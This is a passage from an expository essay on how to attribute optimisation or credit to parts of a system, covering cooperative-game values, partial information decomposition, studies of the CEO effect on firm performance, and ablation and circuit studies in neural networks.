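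But the grouping now changes the scores. The three dials do the same work, and one of them gets 4.00 bits only because it is in a group by itself. If the friend took over the second dial as well as the third, the first dial would get 4.00 bits instead. A manager could therefore move credit from one employee to another by redrawing the organisation chart.

Eyal Winter extended the Owen value in 1989 to groups within groups. Suppose a firm's result is worth 8 bits and needs all four of its staff. The sales department has one person, and the engineering department has a design team of one and a testing team of two. Winter's rule gives each department 4 bits, divides engineering's 4 bits equally between its teams, then divides the testing team's 2 bits equally between its members. The salesperson gets 4 bits, the designer 2 and each tester 1. Without grouping, each person would get 2 bits.

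Both rules need nested groups. If three people work on three projects, with a different pair on each, no order of the three can keep every pair together, because the first and last people also share a project. A firm organised by both department and project would have to choose one structure for the calculation.

### Three boxes instead of one lock

The conflict disappears when no part affects how much another adds, as when each dial locks its own box and we score the boxes separately. The Shapley value, the Owen value, removal scores and stand-alone scores then all give each dial 2.625 bits. Any two dials get 5.25 bits, whether we list them separately or as one part, and all three get 7.875 bits.

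One could therefore accept scores for parts only when the task is separable. Removal scores satisfy the merging condition for every group only in such tasks, and the same is true of stand-alone scores. But this would exclude most of the interesting cases. People form firms because they achieve more together than separately, and engineers install backup systems so that no single system is essential.

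Whether a task is separable also depends on how we rank its outcomes. Suppose we treat the same three boxes as a single task and rank outcomes by how many boxes are open. All three open is worth 9 bits, exactly two is worth 4.54 and exactly one is worth 1.60. A dial's removal score is now 3.90 bits and its stand-alone score is 1.70. The boxes still don't interact, but the third open box adds much more to the score than the first. Anyone who relies on separability therefore has to show that the boxes don't interact and also justify ranking each box's outcomes separately.

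### Groups that share a part

Two project teams may share an engineer, and two pairs of dials may share a dial. To combine two overlapping sets of objects, we add their sizes and subtract the size of the overlap, so that we count nothing twice. With net scores, the corresponding calculation for the first two dials and the last two is

net score of dials 1 and 2 + net score of dials 2 and 3 − net score of dial 2

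For the boxes, this gives 5.25 + 5.25 − 2.625 = 7.875 bits, which is exactly right. For the lock, it gives 1.107 + 1.107 − 0.123 = 2.09 bits, which is too low because the whole lock has 8.98. Removal scores for the lock give 8.859 + 8.859 − 7.875 = 9.84 bits, which is too high.

The 6.89 bits missing from the net scores come from combinations that include both the first and third dials, and neither pair contains both. The calculation is exact whenever what the first part adds to the second does not depend on the third. Redundant parts can also meet this condition: three thermostats that can each do the job give 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits, the correct total, although they are far from separable. A manager who found that two teams' scores combined correctly therefore could not conclude that their members worked independently.

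We can avoid the error by splitting the lock's table into simpler tables, as in the argument for the Shapley value, but assigning each amount to the set that produces it instead of dividing it among the members. Economists call these amounts dividends. A group's net score is the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside it. This holds for nested and overlapping groups, so their scores are always consistent.

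The scores balance because bits that belong to a group are not divided among its members. For example, two thirds of the lock's score belongs to all three dials jointly and to no smaller group. The dividends can also be hard to interpret. A negative dividend, such as the two thermostats' −3, indicates redundancy. But a dividend of 0 can mean either that the members of a pair don't interact or that they have equal amounts of synergy and redundancy, which cancel.

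### A chain rule that depends on order

Information theory offers a quantity that always divides without loss. The relative entropy of an achieved distribution p from a default distribution q is

D(p from q) = Σ p(x) × log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and grows as the achieved one concentrates on outcomes that were improbable by default. If somebody sets all three dials correctly, the relative entropy of their positions is log₂ 512 = 9 bits, the same as the score for opening the lock. For two variables X and Y, the chain rule is

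D for X and Y together = D for X + average D for Y once we know X

Relative entropy gives each of the three dials 3 bits, whatever order we take them in. This seems to be the division three people at the lock would want. But relative entropy, like the entropy a controller removes, doesn't depend on preferences, so a dial that somebody always sets to the wrong position also gets 3 bits.

The tidy division also requires the dials to be independent by default. Suppose gears connect two dials, so that by default both show the same random position. Setting both correctly is worth 3 bits in total. Whichever dial we consider first gets all 3, and the other gets 0, because the gears would have set it anyway. Synergy has the opposite effect. Suppose two switches are by default each up or down at random, independently, and somebody arranges for them always to match, with each still up half the time.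 The switch we consider first gets 0 bits, since by itself it behaves as before, and the second gets 1.

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a related quantity for an outcome with two components, which is the sum of the components' separate scores minus their joint score, averaged over the outcomes. This is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits for the geared dials when both are in the right position, and 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 bits for two independent dials. The quantity measures how many bits we would count twice by scoring the components separately, but does not determine which component should lose them.

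We can divide a net score among the parts as the chain rule divides relative entropy, by switching on the parts in a fixed order and giving each whatever it adds. On the lock, the dials add 0.123, 0.984 and 7.875 bits, which sum to the score for the whole. Dials next to each other in the order get the same total whether we score them separately or as one part, so the first two get 1.107 bits either way. For other dials the totals can differ. The first and third get a total of 7.998 bits when scored separately, but as one part they would get 1.107 bits if switched on before the second dial and 8.859 bits if switched on after it.

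A fixed order therefore preserves completeness and much of the merging condition, but violates equal treatment. Sometimes there is a reason for the order, as in a relay, where the second runner cannot start before the first arrives. But the order in which people turn the lock's dials is a poor guide to how much credit each deserves, since the last person would get 64 times as much as the first for the same work. Averaging over all the orders removes this unfairness, but the result is the Shapley value, which fails the merging condition.

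### Dividing information by who has access to it

A more ambitious theory tries to account for synergy and redundancy separately. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010, and the *Optimizer* page borrows its idea of synergistic information. The theory divides the information that several sources carry about a target. With two sources, it has four pieces, called atoms:

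- redundant information, which either source provides alone;
- unique information that only the first source provides;
- unique information that only the second source provides;
- synergistic information, which takes both sources together.

If two people have seen the same coin flip, they have 1 bit of redundant information about it. The heater's two switches carry 1 bit of synergistic information about whether it is on, because they reveal this only when taken together.

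The atoms should satisfy consistency equations, in which the information in any group of sources equals the sum of the atoms that the group can access. Overlapping groups then share exactly the atoms that both can access, which is what project teams need. But there are too few equations to determine the atoms. Two sources give three equations for four atoms, and three sources give seven equations for eighteen atoms. Researchers have therefore added requirements, but several combinations of these turned out to be impossible to satisfy together.

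Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) review a well-known example in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*. Ann and Ben each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and Carl knows only whether the two results differ. The target is everything that the three know. Any two of these facts determine the third, so the target contains 2 bits of information. Ann's fact is available from Ann alone, or from Ben and Carl together, but not from Ben or Carl alone, so it forms an atom of 1 bit. The same is true of Ben's fact and Carl's, so the three atoms sum to 3 bits, which is more than the 2 bits in the target.

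In this example, counting the repeated bit only twice restores the total. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, show that no such correction works in general. They construct two systems, each with three sources and a three-bit target. In both, each target bit can be read from one source or computed from the other two together, so both systems have the same three atoms of 1 bit. The total is 3 bits in one system, where the target bits are independent, but 2 bits in the other, where two of them determine the third. No formula can recover both totals from the same atoms. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a decomposition must also record how the atoms relate to one another.

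Others would sooner reject a proposed set of atoms than give up the requirement that the atoms sum to the total. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the information a source provides is either also available from another source or not, so the redundant and unique pieces must account for all of it, and if they don't, at least one piece is misnamed. This is a strong reply, since atoms that don't sum to the total would be of little use for dividing anything. But it leaves open which other requirement to drop.

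### Order and context in information atoms

Matthias and colleagues also prove that three requirements cannot all hold, even with only two sources. No atom may be negative. Information about two facts must equal information about the first fact plus information about the second once we know the first. And the answer must not depend on how we label or order the facts.

In their example, Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin and see only their own. How much do they know in common about two facts: how Ann's coin landed and whether the coins differ?

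- Start with Ann's coin. Ben knows nothing about it, so they have nothing in common. Once we know how it landed, Ann has nothing to add about whether the coins differ, so they still have nothing in common. The total is 0 bits.
- Start with whether the coins differ. Neither knows this alone, so they have nothing in common. But once we know it, both can tell how Ann's coin landed. The total is 1 bit.

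This is the order dependence of the chain rule again, in a theory meant to describe which variables carry which information regardless of order. Any two of the three requirements are compatible, so a researcher can choose which one to give up. Matthias and colleagues are least willing to give up independence from labels. Some existing measures give up the chain rule, while others allow negative atoms.

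Negative atoms can be understood as misinformation. Suppose both coins land heads and the target is whether they match. Ann and Ben both know that at least one coin landed heads, which leaves three equally likely cases, and the coins match in only one. This shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true answer, that the coins match, from 1/2 to 1/3. On one measure it scores log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Each person's remaining knowledge brings the probability back to 1/2. The same idea could apply in a team, to work that does harm unless a colleague completes it.

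A further theorem applies when a source is already known, as when a manager takes one employee's work as given and wants to score the others. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. We can calculate the atoms for all the sources, remove those that the known source provides, and regroup the rest, or we can fix the known source's value, calculate the atoms for the other sources, and average over the possible values. Gutknecht proves that with three or more sources the two methods cannot always agree unless some atoms are negative.

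His example amounts to two messengers and a switch. The message is 0 or 1 and the switch is off or on, each with equal probability and independently of the other. When the switch is off, the first messenger reports the message and the second always says 0. When it is on, the second reports the message and the first always says 1. For someone who knows the switch's position, only one messenger's report depends on the message, so the messengers share no information about it.

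Someone who does not know the switch's setting gets 0.31 bits about the message from either messenger alone and 0.5 bits from both. The separate amounts add up to 0.62 bits, so the messengers must share at least 0.12 bits if no atom is negative. The switch by itself carries no information about the message, so removing what it provides leaves this shared amount unchanged. The two methods therefore disagree about whether the messengers duplicate each other's work.

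Merging parts causes trouble here too. Lyu and colleagues (2025) require synergy to stay the same or increase when two of three sources are merged, because synergy between the third source and either member of the pair then counts as synergy with the pair. Similarly, the lock's joint dividend rises from 6.029 bits for three separate dials to 7.752 bits when the first two are treated as one part, because it then includes the dividends of the two pairs that contain the third dial.

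Even a decomposition without these problems would divide information, not optimisation. When the three dials are set at random, their positions together carry only 0.02 bits about whether the lock is open, because a random setting hardly ever opens it. The optimisation score for opening it on purpose is 9 bits. Partial information decomposition can describe how sources depend on one another, but it would need a new quantity to divide before it could assign the lock's 8.98 bits.

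### A different score for the whole

Perhaps a better score for the whole would be easier to divide. The impossibility result of 2023 limits the options. It considers scores that compare an action with a default, given a utility function, and starts from six requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change the score.
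- Adding the same number to every utility does not change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores 0.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The only measures that satisfy all six have the form

score = scale × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default)

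The scale may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action, so such a measure is expected utility in different units and adds little to it. Some of the requirements are open to doubt. For somebody who cares only about money, they make a menial job score higher than a robbery that pays less, although getting away with the robbery is surely harder.

This result does little to settle how to attribute scores to parts, as the lock shows. The lock's net score already has the required form, because it is 9 times the rise in the probability of opening. Yet the dials' removal scores, stand-alone scores and Shapley values, all calculated from that net score, differ as much as before. The result also doesn't determine how the scale should vary between a department and a firm, which may have different defaults.

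Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind *Embedded Agency*, suggested a measure that drops the requirement about averages. It first defines disturbance as how far an action moves the world from its default, for better or worse. The optimisation score is the least disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high. Someone who causes a great upheaval for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the gain. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that would restore the original level.

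The proposal measures disturbance with relative entropy, though other choices are possible. As stated, it takes the relative entropy of the default from the improved distribution. A certain success at the lock then scores infinity, because the default gives some probability to the lock staying closed and the improved distribution gives it none. If the two distributions are swapped, a certain success scores 9 bits, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure. An even chance of opening the lock then scores 3.50 bits instead of 4.5, because the measure no longer averages the scores of the two outcomes.

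This does not make the lock's score any easier to divide among its dials. On the exchanged version, one correct dial scores 0.03 bits, two score 0.58 and three score 9. A dial's removal score is therefore 8.42 bits, against 0.03 on its own, so the synergy is even greater. Neither the impossibility result nor Garrabrant's proposal covers parts, since both compare one default with one action by a single agent.

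The 2023 work left open how scores should add up over a sequence, a question closer to attribution. One suggestion is that the score for going from a first state to a third should equal the score for going from the first to the second plus the score for going from the second to the third. The exchanged version of Garrabrant's measure fails this test on the lock. Setting two dials scores 0.58 bits and going from there to a guaranteed opening scores 3 bits, for a total of 3.58, but the whole change scores 9. Rescaled expected utility passes if the scale stays fixed. But if a different person acts at each stage, the credit again depends on who acted last.

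## Evidence from companies and neural networks

The three boxes are separable because somebody built them that way. We need evidence to tell whether the contribution of a chief executive or a group of neurons can be separated as clearly. Management researchers have studied this question in companies for more than fifty years, and computer scientists can test it in neural networks by switching parts off.

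### What an employer can observe

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that firms exist largely because their members' work is not separable. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks together. Someone who knows only how much the pair loads in a day cannot tell how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz call this team production, meaning that people combine their inputs and the output is not a sum of separate outputs.

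Suppose two men can each load 10 crates a day alone, but together they load 30, because many crates are too heavy for one person. Each man's removal score is 20 crates and his stand-alone score is 10. The removal scores sum to 40 and the stand-alone scores to 20, although the pair load 30.

We can calculate these scores only because we made up the whole table. The employer sees one entry in it, the output when both men work. If that falls from 30 crates to 25, either man may have worked less hard. The employer could learn more by making the men work alone for a few days, but this would reduce output. Alchian and Demsetz argue that measuring each person's contribution is costly, not that it is impossible.

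Their solution is to have someone watch how the members work instead of trying to work out how much of the output each one produced. This monitor keeps whatever is left after paying the others, and so has a reason to watch carefully even though nobody scores the monitor. This may work well for a loading dock, but it measures effort and conduct, whereas an optimisation score depends only on results.

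*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on learning in firms, organisms and machines, considers a more extreme case, in which a business's only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions or billions of decisions and get a single bit of information about all of them combined. If the firm fails, they cannot tell whether the cause was the accountant, the choice of city or a new regulation. According to the essay, the only general remedy seems to be to compare many firms. If the firms act differently, good decisions should on average be more common among the survivors.

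### Dividing the variation in performance

Studies of chief executives make a comparison of this kind. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the first in 1972, covering 167 American companies over twenty years. They attributed 14.5% of the variation in profit margins to differences between leaders. People usually cite their study as evidence that leaders matter little. Thomas (1988) argued that this study and later ones consistently show that individual leaders do make a difference, and supported this with a study of large British retailers.

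The usual method has three steps:

1. Predict each firm's return on assets (its profit relative to the value of what it owns) from the calendar year alone, and note how much of the variation this explains.
2. Add the industry and then the firm, and note the improvement each time.
3. Add the identity of the CEO. The further improvement is the "CEO effect".

In a typical result, from a 2007 study by Crossland and Hambrick, the year explained 3.6% of the variation, the industry 11.8%, the firm 19.1% and the CEO 13.4%. About half remained unexplained.

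The 13.4% is the share of the variance in profit explained by differences between CEOs, not the CEO's share of the profit. The effect would be large at a firm that alternated between excellent and terrible CEOs, but 0 at a firm whose CEOs were all equally brilliant, even if that firm would collapse without one. Variance explained is only a proxy for an optimisation score, because it doesn't compare the firm's results with what they would be without a CEO, and it counts harm the same as help.

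Markus Fitza, a management researcher, argued in 2014 that much of the effect could also be due to chance. He used 19,746 yearly results from 1,425 American firms between 1993 and 2012, and found a CEO effect of 17.7%. He then repeated the analysis with every result replaced by a random number. CEOs could no longer affect the results, but the method still found a CEO effect averaging 13.3% over 100 trials. Subtracting 13.8%, the top of the range he calculated for chance, left an effect of 3.9%.

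Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the analysis with 20,348 yearly results, 1,399 firms and 3,627 CEOs. They left out CEOs who served only one year, because a label that covers a single result fits it perfectly. They found a CEO effect of 18.0% on the real data and 11.0% on random data.

The 11.0% comes from the number of extra labels. With 3,627 CEOs in 1,399 firms, there are 2,228 more CEO labels than firm labels. In random data, each extra label explains on average 1/20,347 of the variation, because the average of a few random numbers rarely equals the overall average exactly. Together, the extra labels explain 2,228/20,347, or 11.0%.

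Subtracting all of this from the real result overcorrects, because the random data are entirely noise, while lasting differences between firms account for much of the real variation. Quigley and Graffin's full model leaves 54% of the real variation unexplained after a correction for the number of labels. If that 54% is noise, the extra labels would account for 11% of it, or about 6 percentage points, leaving about 12 of the 18 points. Quigley and Graffin's own version of this correction leaves 13.0%.

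They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely CEOs differ instead of fitting a separate number to each one. A CEO with a short tenure and extreme results then has less influence on the estimate. The table shows how the CEO's share of the variation depends on the method.

| Method | Real data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| CEO added last | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| CEO added last, corrected for the number of labels | 13.0% | 0.0% |
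| CEO added first | 52.8% | 18.0% |
| CEO added first, corrected for the number of labels | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The CEO's share nearly triples when the CEO is entered first, because anyone who knows who the CEO is also knows the firm and the industry. In the usual order, the CEO, firm and industry together explain 18.0 + 25.8 + 9.3 = 53.1% of the variation, almost exactly what the CEO explains when entered first. As with the dials on the lock, the order changes the shares but hardly changes the total. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of these three, would give the CEO about 34%, the firm 16% and the industry 3%. One argument for the usual order is that most firms existed before their present CEO arrived, so the firm should come first.

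### Luck that lasts as long as a tenure

The multilevel model accounts for luck that varies from year to year, but a CEO may also be lucky or unlucky for a whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin give the examples of a CEO who benefits from a product developed under a predecessor, and of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors. They think such luck will probably cancel out across many CEOs, since it can hide a distinctive performance as well as create one. It would cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures variation. Luck that is independent of ability makes CEOs' results more spread out, so on balance it should exaggerate the effect.

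Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, replied that the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects firms. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, had earlier measured CEOs against a more detailed description of their circumstances and found a much larger effect than the standard method gives. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, generally confirmed the high figure on a larger sample, but the figure fell markedly when they corrected for the number of labels.

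In *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) use a multilevel model that allows one year's performance to carry over into the next. They conclude that the much larger CEO effects are spurious, and that it is also unwarranted to claim that the CEO effect is almost entirely chance.

A stricter test is whether knowing the CEO helps to predict results that were not used to train the model. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 1,245 firms and 1,779 CEOs over 20 years. Adding information about the CEO to machine-learning models made no substantive difference to their predictions on held-back data, and nearly 100 alternative models gave consistent results. This counts heavily against inferring an individual's score from past variation. It is weaker evidence that CEOs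 do nothing, since a CEO may make a large difference that a model cannot predict from the few years on record.

### Taking a chief executive away

*Do CEOs Matter* (2020) examines what happens to firms when their CEOs are in hospital. This comes closer to a removal score because the firm and the CEO stay the same and only the CEO's involvement changes. The hospital stays affected both profitability and investment. The effects were larger for younger CEOs, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that rely on skilled staff. What a CEO adds therefore depends on the firm, so it is not a separable contribution.

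Hospital stays of other senior executives had no similar effect. This could be because only the CEO matters, or because the other executives can cover for one another, as the two thermostats do. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle) compared 2,687 CEOs with 11,501 other executives from 2004 to 2017 and found that the others also matter, though less than CEOs.

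A permanent replacement gives a different default. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) uses records of every Hungarian firm from 1992 to 2022. To allow for chance, it compares real changes of CEO with invented ones, assigned at random to firms whose leadership had stayed the same. A CEO better than the previous one raised the firm's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. In the first ten years of a firm's life, changes of CEO accounted for 30% of the growth in the variation of productivity. Changes of CEO can therefore have a small average effect and still account for a large share of the growth in variation.

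The importance of CEOs may also change over time. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) examined 60 years of American data and found that the CEO effect had risen considerably. Together with the hospital results, this gives some support to those who refuse to give a part a fixed score, but it does not support refusing to score parts at all, because a board deciding whether to replace a CEO can still use an estimate for its own kind of firm.

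### Ten language models and one number

Groups of AI systems are easier to experiment on than boards of directors. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl tested whether such a group behaves as a whole or as a collection of individuals. Ten copies of a language model, such as GPT-4.1, each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The copies received no information about one another's guesses or the size of the group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low.

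When the models respond identically, the total overshoots. If it is 3 too high and all ten models lower their guesses by 1, it becomes 7 too low. The group does better if some members react more than others.

Riedl randomly assigned groups of models to three conditions. In the first, the models had only the basic instructions. In the second, each model also had a persona. In the third, the models had personas and were told to think about what the others might do. He then used information decomposition to look for synergy and redundancy in the information the models provide about the group's future.

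Groups with only the basic instructions had strong synergy over time, but their members showed little coordination. Personas made the members differ in stable ways, and the further instruction led them to complement one another. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did alone. To succeed, the members had to share a direction and play different roles.

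So whether ten copies of the same model form a team can depend on a sentence in their instructions. This fits the view that a boundary is not a permanent property of the parts, and it is a reason not to treat synergy alone as a sign of a collective optimiser. The decomposition describes how the models' guesses depend on one another, but it does not assign any model a share of the group's success.

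### Switching off parts of a network

Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's employer, who could not afford such a test, a researcher can run a neural network on an input, switch off any component, run the network again on the same input and compare the results. This is called ablation, and the fall in performance is a removal score for the component.

Switching a component off means replacing its output with something else, and that replacement is the default. Suppose a neuron's output is always close to 5. If we replace it with 0, later neurons receive a value that never occurred in training, and the network may fail. If we replace it with the neuron's average output, almost nothing changes. Researchers also use the component's output on a different input, which keeps the value realistic but removes what the component had detected in the current input.

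Ablation studies usually measure the fall in accuracy, or in the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, and ablating a component lowers this to 1/8, the log-probability falls by 2 bits. This resembles an optimisation score but is only a proxy for one. It measures how much the component helps the model predict a word, which doesn't require the component or the model to steer anything towards a goal.

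Ablating components one at a time misses their interactions. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou tried to account for these in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which estimates each neuron's Shapley value by sampling. In Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, removing the 30 filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image) with the highest values destroyed nearly all of the network's accuracy. They also used the method to find neurons that bias predictions against minorities and neurons that make a network vulnerable to attack.

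This is good evidence that a large network's performance can be usefully divided among its parts, but it does not show that the 30 filters produced nearly all of that performance. A car also stops when its fuel pump is removed, even though the engine was contributing too. Ghorbani and Zou recommend using the values alongside other tools.

### Parts that compensate

Ablation assumes that the other components carry on as before, or at least that any change in them should count towards the score. This assumption is questionable for language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined how a model recalls facts by ablating its attention layers, which pass information between words. When one attention layer was ablated, another compensated for it. The effect is named after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

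Suppose an early layer adds 4 units of support for the right answer and a later layer adds 1, for a total of 5. When we ablate the early layer, the later one adds 3 instead, so the total falls only to 3. The early layer's removal score is therefore 2 units, half of what it contributes when the model runs normally.

We can recover the 4 units by ablating the early layer while holding the later one at its usual output. Comparing this with an ablation where the later layer can react is the same as comparing a heater whose output is fixed with one that can react to a draught. The loss is 2 units if the later layer can react and 4 if it is held fixed, so on that measure the later layer scores −log₂(2/4) = 1 bit for counteracting the ablation.

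Both numbers are correct. The 2 units are the relevant measure of whether the model could do without the early layer, and the 4 units of which layer normally supplies the answer. The later layer is a backup, like the Go master standing behind Filan.

The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, a common method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to rely on any of them. This suggests that backups can arise without training that deliberately creates them. Some of the last layers also normally pushed down the model's most likely answer. Such a layer can have a negative score for that answer, even though holding back an overconfident guess might make the model more accurate overall.

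The same experiments are somewhat encouraging for people who want to score parts. Ablating one layer usually affected only a few later layers, so the layers are fairly loosely connected. Although the model is not separable, most pairs of its layers may be nearly so.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda followed this up in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. Later components again made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied a lot between pieces of text, and the components sometimes overcorrected. Removing a useful head then improved the result, giving the head a negative removal score. We therefore cannot correct for compensation by multiplying every removal score by the same factor.

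### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms networks have learned, often look for a circuit instead of scoring single components. A circuit is a part of the network that contains at least one path from input to output and can do a particular job by itself. If each job had exactly one circuit, we could give that circuit the job's score and treat the rest of the network as its surroundings.

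*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a network small enough to check every possibility. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

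This test corresponds to a stand-alone score, since it keeps one part and removes everything else. XOR has four possible pairs of inputs, and someone answering at random gets all four right one time in 16, so a perfect set of answers scores 4 bits. Each of the 85 circuits could be credited with those 4 bits, which would give a total of 340 bits for a network that scored 4.

The circuits overlap, so we cannot treat them as 85 independent backups either. Suppose a network has a net score of 3 bits and two perfect circuits, one made of neurons A and S and the other of B and S. Neither circuit works without S. If we add the circuits' scores and subtract the score of S alone, which is 0, we get 3 + 3 − 0 = 6 bits, twice the correct total.

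Asking what a circuit computes does not help much. A circuit can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the other way round". Méloux and colleagues tried to label the neurons in each circuit with simple logical steps of this kind. On average, 535.8 different labellings fitted a circuit's activity, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

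They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that carried it out. They used a causal criterion: if one changes an intermediate value in the algorithm and makes the matching change in the network, the two should give the same output. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 places that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

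Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These counts are too low, because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place for an algorithm.

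Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They consider stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. This would exclude many circuits. But if two circuits can each do the task alone, only the pair together is both sufficient and necessary for it. Applied consistently, the requirement could widen the boundary to include most of the network, which is close to Flint's view that only the whole system optimises.

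Another response is that we do not need a unique explanation, because an engineer who wants to predict or change what a network does can use any circuit that works. This agrees with Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame, at least for the choice of circuit. It fits less well with Filan's hope that whether a system optimises is a mechanical fact that one could read from its code. Filan could answer that Méloux and colleagues have shown only that present criteria are too weak to find that fact.

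Later in 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the correspondence between them can be as complicated as one likes. They matched language models with random weights perfectly to an algorithm for picking the right name to complete a sentence, even though the models could not do this task at all. Like the proof that any behaviour fits some goal, this means that a good fit is evidence only if we restrict the goals or correspondences we allow.

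Individual neurons still have definite scores. A network with six hidden neurons has only 64 sets of them, so a researcher can measure how well the network performs with each set switched on. The researcher can then calculate removal scores, stand-alone scores and Shapley values from these measurements, as with the lock. For these networks and criteria, the experiment does rule out giving one circuit the whole score on the grounds that no other part could have done the job.

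It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations for its behaviour fell as the number of tasks rose to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, which might leave it with fewer interchangeable circuits, but it also has vastly more neurons. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers were too large to search, but its last few layers, which had three neurons each and led to a single output, contained 3,209 circuits that worked.
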